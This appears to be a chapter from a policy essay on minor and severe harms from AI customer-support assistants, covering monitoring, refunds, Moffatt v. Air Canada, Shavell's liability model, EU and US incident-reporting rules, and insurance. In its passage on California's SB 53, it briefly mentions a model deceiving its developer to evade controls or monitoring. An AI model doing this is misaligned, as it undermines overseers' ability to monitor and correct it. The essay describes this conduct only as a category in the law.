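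Ordinary monitoring can miss a harm that has become normal, because a high but stable rate never triggers an alert on a control chart. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow the term "endemic" for harms that persist in this way, and distinguish those under control from those that aren't. They found that statistical models alone couldn't classify a harm reliably, and recommend that experts decide with the models' help. Operators can give these experts better evidence by measuring how harm is distributed.

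To measure harm per person, the support company has to sample customers instead of conversations. If it grades a random 1% of conversations, it has about a 1.4% chance of seeing two or more of the shopkeeper's 18 wrong answers. If it picks 1,000 customers at random, with extra weight on frequent users, and grades everything they asked in a year, it can estimate how many lose more than, say, $100.

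This is more intrusive than reading isolated conversations, and it requires the company to store conversations for longer. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers had to use rated ones to study changes over a year. A company could reduce the intrusion by asking for volunteers, though vulnerable people may be less likely to agree.

Finding the worst-affected group takes a much larger sample. To measure the error rate in each of 20 groups as precisely as the overall rate, the company would have to grade 20 times as many conversations, or about 382,000. Some groups will also look worse than others by chance. If all 20 had the same true rate of 0.5%, the highest measured rate would still be about 0.6%. Staff should therefore check the worst group again with a fresh sample before they act. They should also record how much harm the errors do, because a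 group with an average error rate may suffer far more from each error.

Two companies can check whether their assistants' errors are correlated by asking both assistants the same questions and counting how often both are wrong. If each assistant errs in 0.5% of answers and the errors are independent, both will be wrong about once in 40,000 questions. In a test of 10,000 questions, the companies would probably see no shared errors. If the assistants always failed on the same questions, they would see about 50. Even three or four shared errors would suggest a common cause. Competitors may not want to share their results, so a supplier or regulator may have to run the test.

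## Compensation, liability and reporting duties

Some wrong answers will reach customers whatever precautions the support company takes, but it can financially compensate customers for most of them. Compensation suits harms that are small, reversible and easy to price. It works badly for a severe failure, which may cost more than the company owns.

### What a refund repairs

The $4 cost of a wrong policy answer falls first on the customer. A refund moves that cost to the company, the only party able to correct the assistant, but doesn't return the time the customer spent asking for the refund. A company that refunds nobody saves nothing in refunds by repairing the assistant, whereas if it refunds all 5,000 wrong answers a day, a repair that removes a fifth of them saves it $4,000 a day.

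Handling the claims also costs money. The company gets about 550 reports a day, of which 50 are justified. Checking a report costs $1, and a refund is $4. Checking every report and refunding the justified ones costs $750 a day, while paying every claimant without checking costs $2,200. Because each $1 check saves $4 if the claim is unjustified, checking is cheaper when more than a quarter of claims are unjustified. A company with fewer unjustified claims could save money by paying small claims automatically, at least until dishonest customers learned of this and filed more false ones.

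Most customers who lose money never complain, so a company that waits for claims leaves 4,950 of the 5,000 unpaid. When staff trace a group of errors to one cause, the company can search its records and refund everyone affected. In the gift card example, the assistant gave 800 wrong answers a day, so refunding everyone would cost $3,200 for each day of the fault, compared with about $32 if the company paid only those who complained. The larger bill would also give the company more reason to find the next fault quickly.

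### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company that refuses to pay can face a legal claim, as Air Canada did over its chatbot. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares the same day. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown, but it linked to a page stating that they could not apply after flying.

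Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been negligent in making the statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer.

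Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but didn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

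Moffatt was entitled to the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares. The tribunal calculated this as 650.88 Canadian dollars and added 36.14 in interest and 125 in fees, for a total of 812.02. The individual fares and taxes in the decision give a difference of 670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt 20 dollars.

The decision doesn't settle how accurate a chatbot has to be. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. An operator with a measured error rate and a record of quick repairs might persuade a tribunal that it had taken reasonable care. The decision also leaves open whether a company can avoid liability by contract, because Air Canada relied on contractual terms without supplying a copy of them. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI legal services, notes that providers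 often limit their liability by contract.

### Claims too small to bring and losses too large to pay

Moffatt waited 15 months from the first application to the tribunal's order. Few people would wait that long for $4. The economist Steven Shavell calculated how companies have less reason to be careful when people are unlikely to sue, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), later published as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984).

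In his model, a company spends an amount x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident causes harm h, society does best when the company chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × h

A company that worries only about lawsuits will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The company takes only as much care as would suit a harm of q × min(h, y), where q is the probability that somebody sues after the harm, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm, h, and the company's assets, y.

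Suppose that 1% of the customers who lose money because of the wrong policy answers claim it back. Each $4 loss then costs the company 4 cents on average. The repair that would save customers $4,000 a day would save the company $40 a day, so the company would reject any repair that cost more than that.

Suppose that everyone affected by the severe failure sues, but the company has only 10 million dollars. It can pay at most half of the 20 million dollars in damage, so its expected loss is 10,000 dollars a day. A safeguard that prevented all severe failures would save society 20,000 dollars a day. If it cost 15,000 dollars a day, it would be worth buying for society, but the company would lose money on it because it would save only 10,000.

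Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Enough minor harms can make a company judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* makes this point about small AI firms that offer low-cost legal help to thousands of users. If a firm with 2 million dollars made an error that cost 20,000 users 1,000 dollars each, it could pay only a tenth of the damage.

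A regulator can avoid both problems by requiring a fixed level of care in advance, but it usually knows less about each company's risks than the company does. In Shavell's model, it has to set one standard for everyone, based on the average harm. If a severe failure would cost 2 million dollars at one company and 38 million at another, a regulator that can't tell them apart will require both to take the level of care appropriate for a 20 million dollar loss. That is too much for the first company and too little for the second.

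Shavell concludes that combining liability with regulation is generally best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to exceed it. But if lawsuits are unlikely enough, or companies' assets are small enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. If victims always sue and companies can always pay, liability alone works best.

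In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell adds administrative costs to the comparison and argues that the law already broadly follows this logic. Courts deal with typical accidents mainly through liability, while governments directly regulate many serious hazards to health and the environment.

This supports rules set in advance for catastrophic AI failures. In the basic model, companies know how much harm they could cause. Shavell also considers a version in which the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't, and there regulation can correct companies that underestimate it. If an AI failure has never happened, both the regulator and the companies may be guessing. In that case, the model is a good reason to distrust liability, but it doesn't show that the regulator will choose the right standard.

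Liability may also add little deterrence for some minor harms. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products, because companies lose sales when their products harm consumers and must often meet safety regulations anyway. But lost sales do little to deter harms that customers don't notice, such as an assistant wrongly telling them they have no claim.

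### Bringing small claims together

Weber and Faure (2015), in *Dispersed losses in tort law*, doubt that a rational victim will sue over a small harm that many people share. Somebody has to make legal action more likely, either by combining the claims or by pursuing the company on customers' behalf.

A *class action* combines many people's claims in one lawsuit. *The Class Action Rule* describes class actions as most compelling when each member of a large group suffers a small harm, because the members share the costs and the company has to pay for the whole harm. In a year, the support assistant gives 1,825,000 wrong answers, which cost customers 7.3 million dollars, or 4 dollars per answer. If a lawsuit costs 500,000 dollars, a customer suing alone over one wrong answer would spend 125,000 times the 4 dollars at stake, while a class action over all the wrong answers would cost about 27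 cents per answer.

This works best for a fault with one cause, such as a false gift card rule that the assistant gave to everyone who asked. It is much harder when one customer was told the wrong refund period and another the wrong delivery charge, because each claim depends on its own facts. Fault is also hard to prove if only the company has the records.

Other companies also learn less from lawsuits than one might expect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that most injury and damage cases end in dismissal or settlement. Courts therefore establish the facts in very few of them and set few precedents. A settlement may compensate the support company's customers while the operators of similar assistants never learn what went wrong.

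Consumer agencies can help people who would never hire a lawyer. An agency can investigate a pattern of complaints and seek repayment for everyone affected, including those who didn't complain. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) calls for consumer authorities to give people the information they need to claim compensation. It also leaves in place collective lawsuits and ways of settling disputes outside court.

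### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

The directive imposes *no-fault liability*, under which a manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Claimants therefore don't have to prove negligence, as Moffatt did, which is a considerable advantage. The rules now cover software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. They also treat a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, which matters for AI systems that change every few months.

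But the directive covers only some kinds of damage. The European Parliament's summary lists death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, property damage of any amount now qualifies. Small financial losses are treated differently, as these invented cases show.

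| Harm | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| An assistant wrongly denies a $4 refund | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| A defective update to a smart oven ruins a $30 pan at home | Yes |
| A defective program deletes a family's photos, and recovering them costs $200 | Yes |
| The same program deletes photos that the family can restore free from a backup | Probably not, because there may be no material loss |
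| The program deletes a shopkeeper's business records | No, because the data are for professional use |
| An assistant reveals customers' addresses | No, but data protection law may apply |

The directive therefore does not cover the most common harm in the support example. A customer in Moffatt's position would still need another legal basis, such as breach of contract or negligence, and the directive does not affect such claims.

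The directive counts software as a product but not information, so it doesn't cover false statements in an e-book. Chatbot advice is harder to classify. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the user is injured, a court may have to decide whether the software was defective or the user received bad information.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules in national law. The rules apply to products first placed on the market after 8 December, according to *EU Product Liability Directive*, an update by the law firm Reed Smith. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a review by the law firm Faegre Drinker, found that many countries weren't making progress and that the published drafts already differed meaningfully. Customers in some countries may therefore wait longer for the new rights.

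### Which incidents companies must report

A company can settle one customer's case with a refund and tell no one else. Reporting duties require companies to inform authorities, but the main AI laws impose these duties only for severe harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares how these laws define such harms.

Under the EU's AI Act, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one of these outcomes:

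- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and other serious incidents within 15 days. The duty will apply to high-risk systems once the Act's rules for them take effect. A shop's support assistant would not normally be classed as high-risk.

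This definition excludes near misses, so it wouldn't require a company to report that it had repeatedly restored a power station's settings from a backup. But a case can be serious even if little money is involved. An AI system that illegally rejects a loan application because of the applicant's ethnic origin may breach a fundamental right, whatever the size of the loan.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models and is narrower still. Its definition of a reportable incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as deaths and injuries that result from loss of control over a model or from unauthorised access to its *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Only one type of incident requires no injury or damage: a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a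 materially higher catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report a safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage.

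None of the support assistant's five million wrong answers in 1,000 days would meet any of these definitions. Even its severe failure, at 20 million dollars, would probably fall outside the American laws.

The AI Act requires some attention to lesser harms. Article 72 makes providers of high-risk systems collect and analyse data on how the systems perform after release. But Article 73 does not require a provider to report a steady rise in minor errors that it finds.

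Under Article 88 of the EU's medical device regulation (2017/745), manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and may expose people to unacceptable danger. They measure the increase against the expected rate they had stated in advance. A glucose meter's small errors might never cause a reportable injury, but a rise in those errors could reveal a bad batch before anyone is seriously harmed.

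An AI law could copy this rule, but it would need both parts of the test. If the support company graded every conversation, a rise in wrong answers from 0.5% to 0.53% would be statistically significant on the first day, though it would cost customers only $1,200 a day. If it graded only 10,000 conversations a day, it would take about two weeks to notice a rise to 0.6%. A duty based on statistical significance alone would reward companies for monitoring less. Regulators could prevent this by setting a minimum sample size.

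### All incidents or only serious ones

Sidhu and colleagues cite a CSET proposal that would require companies to report all incidents, whatever their severity, as well as near misses. The main argument is that harms that look trivial individually may be severe in total. An authority that received reports from many companies could also notice a fault that no single company had enough cases to recognise.

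The opposing argument is that reporting would burden companies and the authorities that have to read the reports. If the support company could find all its wrong answers and spent five minutes reporting each, the reporting would cost 12,500 dollars a day, more than half of what the errors themselves cost. At two minutes per report, the authorities would need about 21 officials to keep up with this one company, and about 2,100 for 100 such companies.

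Much of this burden comes from reporting minor harms one at a time. The support company already estimates its error rate, so sending the authority a monthly figure would cost it almost nothing. It could file individual reports only for severe failures and for near misses with the same cause. In the example, the assistant misreads one bulk-change request a day. If each report took an hour, it would cost 30 dollars, far less than the expected loss of 20,000 dollars from each misreading.

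A monthly rate would be useful only if companies counted incidents in the same way, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. When one fault affects many people, or the same model fails at many companies, the authority could count one incident or thousands. The proposed reporting forms also differ. The European Commission's form focuses on harm to users, while CSET's also covers how often a harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it. Those two details would help an authority separate minor harms from severe ones, although a company may not know them when it first reports.

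Even if companies had to report every incident, they could report only those they knew about. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Most users never report minor harms to the company, so authorities also need a channel for voluntary reports from the public.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports *adverse event reporting*, the collection of reports about harm after release, because even perfectly designed policies can't prevent every bad outcome. It says existing regulators could deal with some of the problems that such a system uncovers. It describes thresholds for deciding who must report as imperfect but necessary. Possible measures include the computing used for a model and the number of its users. For frequent minor harms, the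 number of users seems the better measure, because a small model with 50 million users can cause far more of them than a large model with 1,000.

### Dividing the losses with an insurer

Liability already works as a kind of insurance for the victims of accidents, as Shavell notes, but it leaves the liable company with the risk of a large bill. The company can pass that risk on to an insurer, though this makes sense only for losses it couldn't easily absorb.

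Suppose an insurer charges 30% more than the expected loss to cover its own costs and profit. Insurance against wrong answers would cost the support company $26,000 a day instead of $20,000, or about $2.2 million extra a year, and would protect it from a yearly variation of about $11,000 in its losses. Insurance against severe failures would cost the same extra amount, but it would protect the company from a 31% chance each year of a loss that could bankrupt it.

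The company would therefore choose a policy with a *deductible*, the part of each loss that it pays itself. With a deductible of $1 million, it would pay the full cost of all ordinary wrong answers, and even of a bad update that it withdrew within a few days. It would also still have some financial reason to prevent severe failures.

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy such a policy. With assets of 10 million dollars, the support company stands to lose only 10,000 dollars a day on average from severe failures, while full insurance would cost it 26,000 dollars a day. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on advanced AI, explains why governments may have to make insurance compulsory in such cases. The company then pays for expected harm through regular premiums, before any failure. The paper cites strong evidence from environmental law that judgment-proof companies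 behave differently, and research showing that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. In some cases, requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets may work better.

Premiums can also reward safety. If a more reliable backup reduced severe failures from one in 1,000 days to one in 10,000, the expected loss would fall to 2,000 dollars a day and the premium from 26,000 dollars to 2,600. The company would have good reason to pay for the backup. But to lower the premium, the insurer has to know that the backup is better, and it has no more experience of severe failures than the company does. If it charges every operator the same premium, operators save nothing on insurance by being careful.

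Insurers may also refuse to sell cover for risks they can't estimate. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, uncertainty about liability caused a panic in the American insurance market in the 1980s. Vaccine manufacturers, aircraft makers, day-care providers and many others found insurance unaffordable or couldn't get it. If AI insurers reacted the same way, a compulsory insurance law would force operators to shut down their systems, including safe operators who couldn't prove they were safe.

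Insurers can go bankrupt too. If 100 insured companies use the same model and it fails severely at all of them, the claims come to 2 billion dollars. An insurer with 500 million dollars could pay only a quarter of that, and it would have as little reason as the support company to account for the rest when setting premiums.
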